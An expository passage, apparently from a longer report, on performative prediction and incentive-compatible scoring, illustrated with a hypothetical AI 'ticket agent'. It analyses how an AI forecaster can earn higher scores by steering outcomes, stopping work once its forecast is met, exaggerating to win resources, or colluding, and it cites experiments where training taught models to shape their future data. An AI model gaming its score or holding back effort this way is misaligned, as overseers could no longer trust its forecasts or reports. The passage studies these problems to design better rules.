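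Edelstein's *Guidance For Use Of Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a proposal by two law professors, Jonathan Macey and Luca Enriques, to let people trade in prediction markets on what they lawfully know but ban contracts that are open to manipulation. This distinction between knowledge and control may be workable for bets on the weather, but it is harder to apply inside an organisation. As Chakraborty and Das point out, people sometimes know more about an outcome because they can affect it. The ticket agent, for example, can forecast its weekly total better than anyone else partly because it decides when to stop.

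## Forecasts that change the outcome by being announced

An agent that works at its best and keeps honest records can still change the outcome by announcing a forecast, because people who hear the forecast may act on it. Suppose the support desk has a backlog of old tickets, and on Monday the ticket agent announces the chance that the desk will clear it by Friday. The agent can't clear the backlog alone, and the human staff stay late to help if they hear that success is likely but spend their time on something else if they hear that it is hopeless.

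*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a classic case in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a low price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant less wheat, so there is no glut.

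Machine learning has mostly assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the data used to test it. Perdomo and colleagues instead assume that each model produces its own distribution of cases and outcomes once people start using it, and they judge the model by its average error on that distribution.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory alone could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did.

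In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a forecaster can allow for the effect of announcing a forecast. Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph, with the announced probability along the bottom and the probability that results from it up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line across the square shows the result of each possible announcement. If the line is unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point, called a fixed point, is accurate even after everyone has reacted to it.

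The argument fails if the line has a break. Suppose the head of support calls in a second shift whenever the agent announces less than a 50% chance of clearing the backlog. The chance is 90% with the extra shift and 40% without it. Any announcement below 50% is then too low, and any announcement of 50% or more is too high, so the agent can't announce an accurate number. Harel argues that such breaks make accurate public prediction impossible in many cases. These breaks seem likely wherever a forecast triggers a yes-or-no decision. The head of support could avoid the problem by asking for one forecast with the extra shift and another without it, a method that a later section covers.

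### A worked example

Now suppose there is no second shift, and announcing a probability p makes the chance of clearing the backlog 0.3 + 0.5p. If the agent announces 0%, the chance is 30%, and each percentage point it announces adds half a percentage point. A fixed point must satisfy p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so the only one is 60%.

The head of support scores the announcement with a version of the quadratic score in which higher is better. The score is 1 minus twice the squared penalty used earlier, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

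| Announced chance | Chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

The agent gets its best score by announcing that the desk is certain to clear the backlog, although the desk will fail to do so one week in five. The penalty has two parts, one for the forecast's error and one for the event's uncertainty. Announcing 60% produces no error, but the event is very uncertain, so the penalty is 0.24. Announcing 100% adds an error penalty of 0.04 but makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the uncertainty penalty to 0.16, for a total of 0.20.

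In this case the exaggeration helps, because the desk clears its backlog more often. But the score rewards the agent for pushing towards whichever outcome is already more likely, even if it is the worse one. If the backlog were larger and the chance of clearing it were 0.2 + 0.5p, the fixed point would be 40%, and the agent would score best by announcing 0%. The staff would give up, and the chance would fall to 20%.

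Perdomo and colleagues have names for the two competing forecasts. A forecast is performatively stable if, given the outcomes that followed from announcing it, no other forecast would have scored better. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself bring about. In the original example, 60% is stable and 100% is optimal. The 100% forecast isn't stable because the desk succeeds in 80% of weeks when it is announced, so a forecast of 80% would have scored better on those outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, being stable is the same as being a fixed point.

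Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same conflict as one between learning and steering. A forecaster can lower its error by learning the existing pattern or by steering people towards one that is easier to predict. Suppose the agent has been announcing 60% and switches to 100%. If nobody reacted, the chance would stay at 60% and the penalty would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. Because the staff do react, the penalty falls to 0.20 instead, so the switch lowers the agent's error only through steering.

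### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the outcome probabilities that result from announcing it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. If the relationship between announcement and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome no chance.

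A small change to the worked example shows why. If the agent announces 61% instead of 60%, the true chance rises to 60.5%, so the forecast is off by half a point. Because the error is squared, it adds only 0.000025 to the penalty. The event also becomes slightly less uncertain, which lowers the penalty by about 0.001, or roughly 40 times as much. Near a fixed point, a slightly dishonest forecast adds almost no penalty for error. Under the quadratic score, the gain disappears only if changing the announcement has no effect on the true chance at that point, or if the fixed point is exactly 50%, where a small shift in either direction barely changes the uncertainty.

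In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, a newspaper's AI announces the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw theirs. The formula chosen for the readers' reaction has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, meaning that each of these forecasts is accurate once announced. Under the quadratic score, the forecasts of 10% and 90% score 0.82 each and the forecast of 60% scores 0.52. The AI scores higher, 0.89, if it announces that a run is certain, even though the chance of a run under the formula is then about 95%.

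The forecast's influence on the outcome limits how large the error can be. Under the quadratic score with two outcomes, the error is at most the largest effect of one announced point multiplied by the distance between the announcement and 50%. In the worked example, that effect is half a point and the distance is 50 points, so the best-scoring forecast can be off by at most 25 points. It is off by 20. If each announced point moved the chance by only a tenth of a point, the error could not exceed five points.

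The limit also depends on the scoring rule. It is less than half as large for the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With this score, the ticket agent would do best to announce about 82%, and the desk would succeed about 71% of the time. The agent would never announce 100% here, because a single failure would then bring an infinite penalty.

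Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under 948 randomly generated reactions to see how large the errors might be with more outcomes. The average error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, was 0.10. This is about the error from setting one probability seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The location of the fixed point affected the error at least as much as how strongly the outcomes responded. The simulation shows that the problem doesn't require a specially chosen example, but it can't be used to estimate how often real forecasts go this far wrong, because the reactions were random and linear.

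### Trying to repair the score

For an event that either happens or doesn't, a principal who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the announced probability. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. A model trained this way might forecast well at some probabilities and badly at others.

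With three or more outcomes, even this repair is impossible. If the principal knows only a limit on the forecast's influence, every proper scoring rule has some minimum worst-case error, and when the influence is weak, that minimum grows at least in proportion to it. The head of support would face this problem when asking for the chances that the desk clears all, part or none of the backlog.

Perdomo and colleagues show that adding a term to the loss function that penalizes large parameter values can bring stable and optimal models closer together. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit probability forecasts, because the extra term would reward false reports even when nobody reacted to them.

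*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that penalizes the forecaster if it finds a misreport. The expected penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the probability that held before the announcement. Combined with a strictly proper scoring rule, the audit still leaves some incentive to misreport unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose the ticket agent's expected penalty is the squared distance between its announcement and 60%. Its best announcement falls from 100% to 70%. Making the penalty ten times as large lowers it to 61%, but no finite penalty lowers it to exactly 60%.

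Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of rewarding accuracy. With only the audit to face, the forecaster does best to report what it believes. But the auditor needs some independent way of knowing the right probability. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from a training score, but would still have to work out how large it should be.

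Chan also defines honesty differently from Oesterheld and colleagues. In one of Chan's models, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. If the candidate's chance is 80% before the announcement, announcing 80% lowers it to about 69%. A forecaster who reports 80% passes the audit, but anyone who relies on that number will be misled. The head of support needs a forecast that is accurate after the announcement in order to plan, so this kind of audit could reward the wrong forecast.

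Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, instead makes several forecasters compete for the same points, an approach designed for forecasts that guide a decision.

### Does training produce this behaviour?

A model is more likely to learn to exaggerate if its training gives it credit for changing the outcome.

Suppose a developer regularly retrains the ticket agent on what happened after its recent announcements. If the agent first announces 100%, the desk clears its backlog 80% of the time, so the retrained agent announces 80%. The success rate then drops to 70%, and the next versions announce 70%, 65% and 62.5%. Each round halves the distance to the fixed point at 60%. The agent ends up there even though a higher announcement would have scored better, because each round trains it to match the latest success rate as if its announcements didn't affect that rate.

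Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the error formula is suitably curved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close to each other. If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle. For the second shift in the earlier example, announcing 40% would bring in extra staff and raise the success rate to 90%. After retraining, the agent would announce 90%, the extra staff would not come in, and the rate would fall back to 40%.

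Other methods reward the agent for changing the outcome. Suppose the developer tries one version that announces 60% and another that announces 100%, each for several months, and keeps the one with the higher average score. The exaggerating version, which announces 100%, wins. Oesterheld and colleagues note that some common forms of reinforcement learning, which adjust a model according to the total reward its outputs earn, would have the same effect. So would an automated search that picks the training settings that lead to the best accumulated score.

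The essay *Predictors as Agents* argued that even a system trained only to predict would end up steering the outcomes it predicts.

1. People act on a powerful predictor's output, so its predictions affect what happens.
2. A good enough predictor will learn this, and will have to look for predictions that remain accurate once people have seen them.
3. In a complicated world there will be many of these fixed points, and some will be easier to predict than others.
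4. The predictor will choose the one on which it scores best, and so it will be shaping the world to suit its score.

In the essay's example, Bob suspects a colleague, Alice, of plotting against him, and consults the predictor. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Either prediction would come true, and the predictor would give whichever was easier to get right.

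The author later concluded that the argument was wrong, because the fourth step doesn't follow from ordinary training. Suppose the predictor gives the denunciation 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30%. Its training data will then contain the two in the same proportions, so it already matches the data and training doesn't push it to change, even if the reconciliation is easier to predict. The predictor isn't searching for the world with the best score, though it may still drift towards patterns that are simpler to learn.

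This correction seems right for a model that only matches its data, but it doesn't cover one that compares possible announcements by the score each would earn. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations, even if its training rewarded the right thing.

The first experiments on this question used very small systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes tests in which a model could improve its score either by predicting well or by changing its future data. In one test, the model guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number was no longer random in the next round and became easy to predict.

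Models trained the ordinary way passed this test, guessing close to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. With large populations, models often learned to guess wrong in one round to make a later round easier. The scoring formula was the same, but the outer selection process favoured models that had made their own later rounds easier, which ordinary training had never rewarded.

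Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each possible action, sometimes failed a second test without any outer selection. It should have considered only its immediate reward, but in three of five runs it kept choosing the action that would help it later, doing so about 80–90% of the time. The algorithm repeated most of its actions from one round to the next, so it attributed the benefits of its previous action to its current one. A developer therefore can't rule out such behaviour just by setting a system to ignore future rewards.

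Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learned to predict what its readers would click. Population-based training made the service more accurate and also made its readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker models couldn't learn to exploit the effect. To prevent it, they tried moving models between copies of the environment, so that the changes one model caused would benefit another. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. The simulation was designed so that readers' interests would change, so the result shows that training can exploit such an effect, not that real news services do.

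Theory also identifies some safer methods, including no-regret learning, in which the agent aims to do nearly as well over time as the best alternative forecaster would have done. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternative on the outcomes that followed the agent's own announcements. Under this comparison and some technical conditions, the agent's average regret goes to zero if and only if its average forecasting error does. The agent's forecasts may still move back and forth between several fixed points. If the alternative is instead scored on the outcomes its own announcements would have caused, the method leads back to the best-scoring forecast and its errors.

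Prediction markets can also come close to a fixed point if every trader is small. Each trader then has too little effect on the price to gain much by moving the event, unlike the students who rated the teacher they were betting on.

### When an accurate forecast does harm

These methods solve the problem of inaccurate forecasts, but an accurate forecast can still help cause a disaster. In the bank-run example, announcements of 10% and 90% are both accurate, but the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. A head of support or a newspaper editor who checked only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either announcement.

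With retraining, the final forecast would depend on where the newspaper's AI happened to start. If it first announced 50%, the chance of a run would be slightly lower than 50%, and repeated retraining would bring the forecast down to 10%. If it first announced 70%, the chance would be slightly higher than 70%, and retraining would bring the forecast up to 90%. Starting at 50% instead of 70% could therefore save the bank. A forecaster that chose between fixed points to improve its score might leave the bank worse off than luck would, but retraining isn't guided by the bank's interests either. The section on Scientist AI returns to how a forecaster might choose among fixed points.

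The forecaster can't detect the mistake from its own data. Suppose a lender forecasts a 30% default rate for some group, charges that group a high interest rate, and 30% default. At a lower rate only 10% might have defaulted, and a forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate. But the lender has no evidence of this because it never offers the lower rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges what we already believe. To find out, the lender would have to offer some borrowers a lower rate.

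Stability doesn't even guarantee a good score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable models can settle on the one with the highest error, once we count each model's effect on its data. This happens if the ticket agent becomes more influential, so that the chance of clearing the backlog is 0.1 + 0.8p. Retraining then leads to the fixed point of 50%. That forecast is accurate, and the desk clears its backlog in half of all weeks, but it scores 0.50, lower than any other announcement would. Announcing either 0% or 100% would score 0.80. The desk would clear its backlog in 10% of weeks if the agent announced 0%, and in 90% if it announced 100%.

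Better tests of accuracy don't remove the difficulty. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence events and still make predictions that no practical computation can distinguish from what happened. It also raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable, since they can pass the test partly by influencing the events. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's purpose as finding models that work well on the data they themselves bring about. That standard covers only how well a model fits those data, so whether people are better off as a result has to be judged separately.

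Sometimes the most useful forecast is one that leads people to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a disease so that doctors can prevent it. Similarly, when the ticket agent warns that the desk has a 40% chance of clearing its backlog, the head of support may bring in a second shift, which raises the chance to 90%. The warning helped, but the agent loses points for it if the head of support scores the agent only on accuracy.

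## Payment rules that reward honest forecasts and full effort

A payment formula can reward accurate forecasts without giving the agent a reason to stop working once it meets its forecast. The Soviet Union introduced such a formula for its enterprises in 1971. Economists and computer scientists have since worked out which formulas succeed, and under what assumptions about the agent.

### The Soviet bonus reform of 1971

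In Weitzman's model of the reform, planners gave each enterprise a tentative target, a bonus for meeting it, and three rates. The enterprise could then promise more or less than that target. It earned b for each unit it promised and a smaller rate, a, for each unit above the promise. It lost a larger amount, c, for each unit it fell short.

Suppose the head of support pays the ticket agent this way, with $1 for each ticket promised (b), 50 cents for each ticket closed beyond the promise (a) and a $3 penalty for each ticket short of it (c). If the agent knew on Monday that it could close exactly 80 tickets, it would earn the most by honestly promising 80. It would earn $80 for that promise, compared with $75 for promising 70 and $60 for promising 90.

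When the total is uncertain, the agent has to weigh the risk of falling short.

1. Promising one more ticket earns the agent b.
2. If it reaches the higher promise, that ticket no longer counts as an extra, so the agent gives up a. Its net gain is b − a, or 50 cents.
3. If it falls short, it pays the penalty on one more ticket. Its net loss is c − b, or $2.
4. Let P be the probability of meeting the promise. The agent should keep raising the promise as long as its expected gain, P(b − a), exceeds its expected loss, (1 − P)(c − b).
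5. The gain and the loss are equal when P = (c − b)/(c − a).

With these rates, P is 2/2.5, or 80%. The agent therefore promises 68 tickets, a total it can reach in 33 of the 41 equally likely cases. It earns $71.80 on average, compared with $70 if it promises 60 and $67.20 if it promises 80.

The promise of 68 is well below the agent's average, but it doesn't mislead a head of support who knows the formula. The agent will reach 68 in about four weeks out of five. The head of support can get a more ambitious promise by changing the rates. Soviet guidelines set c at least 30% above b, and a at least 30% below b. If both gaps are exactly 30%, P is 50%, and the ticket agent promises 80.

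Weitzman advised planners to set b in proportion to the value of a unit they can count on, a in proportion to the value of an unexpected unit, and c in proportion to the cost of a missing unit. The support desk pays $5 a ticket for staff booked in advance and $10 for overtime, so a promised ticket saves it $5 and a missing one costs it $10. If an unexpected ticket is worth $1, because it clears the queue early, P is 5/9 and the agent promises 78 tickets. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously worked out their rates this way.

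### How the reform fared

Five years after the reform began, Weitzman called it a clever innovation but withheld final judgement. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding the procedure, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply the formula after unforeseen events.

Soviet managers seem to have made little use of their freedom to choose targets, so the targets revealed little. Wang (1993), in *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems*, a thesis on Chinese state enterprises, relays a 1979 observation that managers mostly kept the planners' tentative target. They may have feared that lowering it would hurt their careers and that raising it would mean more risk and work. The planners may also have already raised the tentative targets to keep bonuses down.

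The planners were supposed to fix the rates for five years, which weakened the ratchet effect but did not end it. In the lecture slides *The Socialist Economic System*, Grigoriadis blames the ratchet effect for the reform's failure and adds that a similar scheme worked at IBM because managers there could leave for another employer. The slides give no data, but this explanation fits the experiments in which workers almost stopped holding back when employers competed for them.

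The failure isn't evidence against the formula if the planners could not commit to it. Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model* that letting an enterprise revise its target generally works better than imposing a fixed one, assuming the planners stick to the rules they announce.

### Gonik's sales scheme at IBM Brazil

In 1978 Jacob Gonik described a similar scheme for IBM's salespeople in Brazil. The company gave each salesperson a quota, and the salesperson replied with a forecast. Someone who forecast the quota and sold that much earned 120% of a standard bonus. Someone who sold the same amount after forecasting half the quota, or one and a half times the quota, earned 90%.

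The formula amounts to a commission minus a deduction for forecast error. Selling one full quota earned 120%, and missing the forecast by one quota, in either direction, cost 60%. In Weitzman's terms, a is 60, b is 120 and c is 180, so P is 50%. A salesperson earned the most on average by forecasting the level that sales were equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Selling more always increased pay, because even a sale beyond the forecast added twice as much in commission as it lost through the deduction.

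However, the bonus still depended on sales as a share of the quota, so a lower quota raised the bonus for the same sales. If the company based quotas on past sales, salespeople could gain by holding back.

*Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* compares Gonik's scheme with a menu of straight-line pay plans. One plan might offer a high salary and a low commission, and another the reverse. People who expect to sell a lot choose the high commission, so their choice reveals what they expect. Companies need this information to decide how much to produce and keep in stock.

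A company can also add a forecast-error penalty to its existing pay plan. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker, 2018) studies such a penalty for a sales division that forecasts demand while an operations division orders the goods. If the sales division could also turn customers away, the penalty for each unit of error would have to be smaller than what the division earns from a sale. Otherwise, it would do better to stop selling once it reached its forecast.

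### How a worker and a manager can collude

In many organisations one person does the work and another forecasts the result. Bacon and colleagues study a manager who must predict how long a software worker will take to finish a task. The worker tells the manager what they know, the manager announces a prediction, and the worker then does the task. The worker can't finish faster than their best effort allows, but can slow down or pretend that a finished task is incomplete. The company sees only the prediction and the reported finishing time, and uses them to score both people.

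The researchers wanted a scoring system with four properties.

- **Information sharing:** the worker gains by telling the manager everything relevant.
- **Report the mean:** the manager gains by predicting the average time the task would take at best effort.
- **Best effort:** the worker gains by finishing as soon as possible, whatever the prediction.
- **Collusion-proofness:** the two can't raise their combined score by agreeing on a false prediction or on slower work.

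Paying the worker for speed and the manager for accuracy may not be enough to get honest forecasts and full effort. Let x̂ be the predicted time and x′ the actual time. Suppose the worker's score is 2x̂ − x′, and the manager's is a constant minus (x̂ − x′)². For any given prediction, the worker still gains by finishing sooner. If the worker does so, the manager's best prediction is the mean time.

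But the worker also gains two points for every hour the manager adds to the prediction, and so has a reason to hide information that the task will be quick. Both can score higher by colluding. Suppose a task takes either 8 or 12 hours at best effort, with equal probability. If both are honest, the manager predicts 10, the worker scores 10 on average, and the manager loses 4 points for error. If they agree that the manager will predict 20 and the worker will take exactly 20 hours, the worker scores 20 and the manager loses nothing, but the task takes twice as long as it would on average at best effort.

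The paper's main theorem describes every smooth scoring system that has all four properties, when the company can't rule out any beliefs that the two might hold. Each person's score must have the form

f(x′) + G(x̂) + (x′ − x̂)G′(x̂)

where f depends only on the actual time, G is a convex function (one whose slope, G′, never falls as x̂ rises), and the two people may have different versions of f and G. In addition, finishing later must never raise the worker's score or the combined score.

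The part with G makes it best to predict the mean. It gives the height, at the actual time, of the tangent to the curve G at the predicted time. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the tangent that is highest at the mean is the one that touches the curve there. The part with f must then penalise delay enough that slowing down to match the prediction never raises the agent's payment.

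For tasks that take at most 20 hours, the company could give both people the score −50x′ + 2x′x̂ − x̂². An extra hour then lowers each person's score by at least 10 points, whatever the prediction. In the example, honesty and best effort give each person an average score of −400. Predicting 20 hours and taking 20 gives each −600, and the milder plan of predicting 12 and always taking 12 gives each −456. Both people now share the reward for accuracy and the penalty for delay, so they gain nothing from a secret agreement.

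### Several tasks and several forecasts

Negative scores give a worker who does one task after another a reason to work slowly. If the worker loses 400 points on every task, finishing fewer tasks means losing fewer points. Bacon and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for each completed task that is large enough to keep the total from falling below zero. The ticket agent doesn't have this problem if the head of support scores it once a week, because working slowly doesn't reduce how often it is scored.

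A worker may also be able to split a task into parts and forecast each one. If scores can never be negative, the quadratic version of the rule rewards splitting even when finishing one part doesn't help the worker predict the next, so the company pays for extra forecasts that are no more accurate. The company can instead allow negative scores on the parts and pay its bonus only for the whole task. It can then set the rule so that workers split off a part mainly when its duration helps predict the rest.

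Payment rules are harder to design when people can update their forecasts. If the company averages the scores of all their forecasts, they can submit a batch just before finishing, when they already know the answer. If it asks for forecasts at fixed intervals, they may slow down to fit in one more. Bacon and colleagues left this problem unsolved. A head of support who wants a fresh forecast on Wednesday could avoid the problem by scoring only Monday's.

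The researchers developed their rules with a real system in mind. Since 2009 IBM had scored workers and managers using "Blue Sheets", which recorded the manager's prediction of how much effort a task would need and how long the task actually took. The scoring had none of the four properties, and the data suggested some collusion. Much of the data was self-reported, so the researchers drew no strong conclusion about how common collusion was.

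### A score for the ticket agent

The formula is simpler for the ticket agent because higher output is better. Let Y be the number of tickets it closes and F its forecast, and let its score be 2YF − F². Each extra ticket adds 2F points, so the agent never gains by stopping early if closing tickets has no downside for it. If it expects to close 80, its expected score is 160F − F², which is highest when F is 80.

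We can also write the score as Y² − (Y − F)². The second term is the squared penalty that led the agent to forecast 60 and stop there. The first term rewards output, and this reward always outweighs the penalty.

| Forecast | What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Works at its best all week | 6,400 |
| 80 | Stops at 80 | 5,580 |
| 60 | Works at its best all week | 6,000 |
| 60 | Stops at 60 | 3,600 |

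The score also removes the agent's reason to choose easy work. In the queue of simple requests, the agent would close exactly 70 every week and earn only 4,900 points. It also gains 1,600 points by installing the Monday-afternoon update that adds ten tickets a week, even though the update makes its forecast of 80 too low.

The formula gives the agent a menu of pay plans, each with a fixed deduction and a constant rate per ticket. Forecasting 80 selects a plan that deducts 6,400 points and pays 160 for each ticket closed, while forecasting 60 selects one that deducts 3,600 and pays 120. The higher rate is worth the larger deduction only if the agent expects to close enough tickets.

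### When effort has a cost

Bacon and colleagues assume that the worker doesn't mind working, or that other incentives already make up for the effort. Suppose the agent loses 100 points for each ticket it closes, perhaps because the developer deducts points for computing time. If it forecasts 80, each ticket still adds 160 points, so it should keep working. If it works at its best, 80 is still its best forecast. A designer who checked the forecast and the effort separately would conclude that the rule works.

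But the agent can change both its forecast and its effort. Forecasting 80 and working at full effort earns an average of 6,400 points and costs 8,000, a net loss of 1,600. Forecasting zero and closing no tickets earns and costs nothing. The agent therefore does best by staying idle, even though changing only its forecast or only its effort would leave it worse off. A lower forecast makes each ticket worth less, so the agent closes fewer tickets, which makes the low forecast accurate.

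Full effort is better for the agent than idleness only if the effort on each ticket counts as a loss of less than 80 points, half of what a ticket earns at a forecast of 80. If the head of support would notice any total below 60, the agent's alternative is to forecast 60 and stop at 60, and full effort is still better for the agent as long as the loss per ticket is less than 140 points. The Soviet formula needs a similar check. At rates of 50 cents, $1 and $3, an agent that spends 70 cents on each ticket will promise 65 instead of 68 and stop when it reaches 65.

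The head of support can solve the problem by adding a flat payment for each ticket that at least covers the cost. The theorem allows this because the payment depends only on the outcome. However, too large a reward for output can discourage the agent from working on its forecast. Suppose the agent could learn its exact total for the week by studying the queue on Monday, but this took as long as closing one ticket. Perfect forecasts would raise its average score by 140 points, but closing one ticket fewer would lower it by 159, so the agent would score higher by not studying the queue.

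If tickets took the agent no effort, the head of support could subtract 100 points for each one and refuse forecasts below 60. Each ticket would still add at least 20 points, so the agent would still work at its best, but studying the queue would now leave it 81 points better off. The right adjustment depends on how much effort the agent's work and its research each take, and the principal may know neither.

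*Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* reaches a similar conclusion about experts who must gather information before they forecast. To make an expert do the right amount of research, the principal needs to know a lot about the expert's costs, which is an argument for employing experts rather than hiring consultants. Braverman and Oshri (2014), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, propose an auction for principals who don't know those costs. It selects the best expert for the job and leaves the principal as well off, on average, as if the second-best expert worked in-house, while the winner keeps the extra value from being the better expert.

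### Rules that never reward sabotage

A prediction market can reward employees for obstructing a project they have bet against. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a scoring rule principal-aligned if it never gives agents a reason to make the principal worse off. They describe all the proper scoring rules that meet this condition.

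If the agent can shift probability between any outcomes, a rule that rewards honest forecasts and full effort must meet two conditions. Once the agent has announced its forecast, its pay must never fall when the outcome gets better for the principal, and it must be the same for outcomes that the principal values equally. Otherwise the agent could gain by swapping one outcome for another at the principal's expense. The score 2YF − F² meets both conditions if the principal values every ticket equally, but the quadratic score, which rewarded the agent for stopping at 89 tickets, does not.

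Even with one agent, this safety makes the forecast less informative. The score 2YF − F² rewards only an accurate average. An agent that always closes 80 tickets and one that closes anywhere from 60 to 100, averaging 80, make the same forecast and earn the same average score. A head of support who wants to know the chance of a very bad week has to work it out from earlier results.

When there are several agents, a principal-aligned rule can cost more money than an ordinary one. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the ratio of the two costs grows in proportion to the number of agents.

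Suppose two agents share a ticket queue and take turns forecasting Y, the total number of tickets they will close that week. As in many prediction markets, each agent earns its forecast's score minus the score of the forecast before it. The first agent forecasts 80. The second expects 70 and changes the forecast to 70. The new forecast scores 140Y − 4,900 and the old one scores 160Y − 6,400, so the second agent earns 1,500 − 20Y. If the total averages 70, it earns an average of 100 points for correcting the forecast, but each additional ticket that either agent closes reduces its earnings by 20 points.

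The head of support has to pay the second agent at least another 20 points a ticket to make it willing to work. A larger correction would require a larger payment. An ordinary market is cheap because each forecaster in effect pays the previous one, and the principal pays only for the final forecast. If every forecaster can also do damage, the principal may have to give each of them a separate stake in success.

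### A stake in the decision

An agent may also care about what the principal does with the forecast. Wang explains how this can remove the Soviet formula's incentive for honest forecasts when planners use them to allocate machinery. Suppose a factory can make exactly 80 units with its current machines and 90 with one more. At rates of 0.5, 1 and 3, it earns 80 by promising 80. If promising 92 would win it the extra machine, it could make 90, pay a penalty of 6 and still earn 86. The planners would then give this factory the machine to make 10 more units, even if another factory could have used it to make 11 more.

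Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, works out how to pay an expert with such a stake. In the paper's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster by a proper scoring rule, minus whatever the mayor's decision was worth to the forecaster. The forecaster's total benefit from the payment and the decision is then just the score.

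Suppose the head of support will give the ticket agent a second queue next month if it forecasts at least 85 tickets, and the queue is worth 100 points to the agent. The agent expects to close 80. Forecasting 85 lowers its average score by 25 points, so it gains 75 by exaggerating. If the head of support subtracts 100 points whenever the agent gets the queue, exaggerating leaves it 25 points worse off on average. The head of support doesn't have to announce the threshold in advance, only promise to subtract the value to the agent of whatever they decide.

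The forecaster might refuse to take part if this left them worse off than staying silent. To rule that out, whatever they believe the mayor would do without their forecast, their total payoff must be at least as good as getting their favourite decision. This can be expensive if the forecaster has a lot at stake and wants something very different from the mayor. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little at stake or whose interests are similar to the principal's. The extra cost again tends to grow with the number of experts.

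The principal also has to know what each decision is worth to the expert. If the principal knows every such value to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit is δ if the principal estimates all the values in the same way, for example by always taking the middle of the range. In that case, a δ of 25 points would keep the ticket agent's forecast within five tickets of the truth, because the agent loses 5², or 25, points by moving it five tickets away. A false forecast does harm only if it changes the decision, which it can do only when the truth is close to the threshold. The harm is then small, because the principal has little reason to prefer one option to the other.

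### Where the assumptions fail

Holmstrom won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, but he recalls in his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), that his first attempt to design incentives, for a company's investment planning, failed. The formulas in this section are also easy to misapply, because each depends on assumptions about the agent and its work.

These payment rules assume that the agent cares only about its average score. Weitzman found that enterprises that disliked risk would choose lower targets than the formula predicts. An agent that dislikes risk would likewise make lower forecasts under the score 2YF − F². At best effort, a forecast of 80 earns between 3,200 and 9,600 points, while a forecast of 60 earns between 3,600 and 8,400. A cautious agent might accept a slightly lower average for the narrower range. It would still have no reason to stop early, because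 each extra ticket is certain to raise its score.

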